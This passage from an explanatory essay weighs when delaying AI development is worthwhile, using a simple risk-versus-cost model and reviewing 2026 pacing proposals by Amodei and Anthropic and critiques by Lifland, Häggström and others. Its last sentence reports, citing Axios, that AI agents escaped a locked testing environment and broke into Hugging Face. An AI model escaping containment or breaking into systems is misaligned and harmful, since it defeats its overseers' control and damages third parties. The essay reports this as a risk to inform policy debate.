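Passengers can also wait while the engineers repair the plane. Suppose the repairs would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, but the delay would cost a share *d* of the value of arriving. Waiting beats boarding now when

0.98 × (1 − *d*) > 0.90

which means that *d* must be less than about 8.2%. The value of the destination drops out, so the result is the same for a holiday and for a cure. People who disagree completely about the benefits of AI can therefore agree that a delay is worthwhile, provided they agree on what it costs.

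How long a delay of this cost would last depends on whose interests count:

| What a year's delay costs | Yearly loss | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths at the rate Bostrom assumes | 2.5% | About 3.4 years |
| Deaths at today's rate | 0.8% | About 11 years |
| An invented risk of some other catastrophe ending humanity | 0.1% | About 85 years |

If safety work halved the danger every year, the risk would fall from 10% to 2% in about 2.3 years, which is short enough to justify waiting in all three cases. If it removed only a tenth of the danger each year, the same drop would take about 15 years, and only people concerned with humanity's long-term survival should wait that long. The dispute over a pause is therefore partly about how quickly researchers can make AI safer.

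*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. The post's table of the best pauses contained a programming error. In the corrected code, released in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

A delay can also backfire. Bostrom warns that a pause might move the work to less careful developers or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in a sudden, more dangerous leap when it ended. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to accept another when they needed it, and a temporary one could become permanent. In the boarding rule, these dangers either make waiting more harmful or reduce how much safety it adds. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

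### The pacing proposals of 2026

Delay was no longer a purely theoretical option by 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a July letter, AI company employees requested tools for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that this preparation has to start before the danger is obvious, because companies and governments that wait until then will be unable to coordinate or will do it badly.

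In November, Amodei followed his September call for a slower pace with a more detailed essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Much as Russell had about fixed odds, he argued that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their systems. This is a fair criticism of the boarding rule, in which *p* is given, and it is also the main argument for waiting.

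He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this delay among the essay's five principles, as a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

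Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. For the first 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable.

*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. A six-week delay probably achieves so little because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals don't stop. Even if safety work were halving the risk every year, three extra days would only lower it from 10% to about 9.94%. That would still save about 4.5 million lives in expectation, compared with roughly half a million people who die in three days, so a tiny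 delay can be worthwhile. But lowering the risk to 2% would take two years or more.

Häggström was harsher about the 14-day wait. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he wrote that 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. Even over six generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days.

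Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. They want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate, and to resume slowly if the talks fail. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. A modest slowdown could achieve most of what a long pause would if he is right about how quickly researchers can make AI safe, but if Lifland is right, most of the danger would remain after Amodei's waiting periods.

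In their talk, Harris and Raskin also asked for AI to be delayed, not abandoned. They wanted slower public release, and they wanted companies to show that their systems were safe instead of leaving citizens to show that the systems were dangerous. They expected the objection about China and replied that Chinese developers were learning from American releases, so releasing less would slow them down too. Yet their question about the plane allows only boarding or staying behind, and leaves out delay.

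Their plan resembles Bostrom's more than their opening question suggests. Both would let research continue but delay widespread use. They also share a weakness, because an AI system can do harm before its release, unlike a plane, which can't crash while it is still in the hangar. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a locked testing environment, as Axios reported, so a slower public release would not have stopped them.
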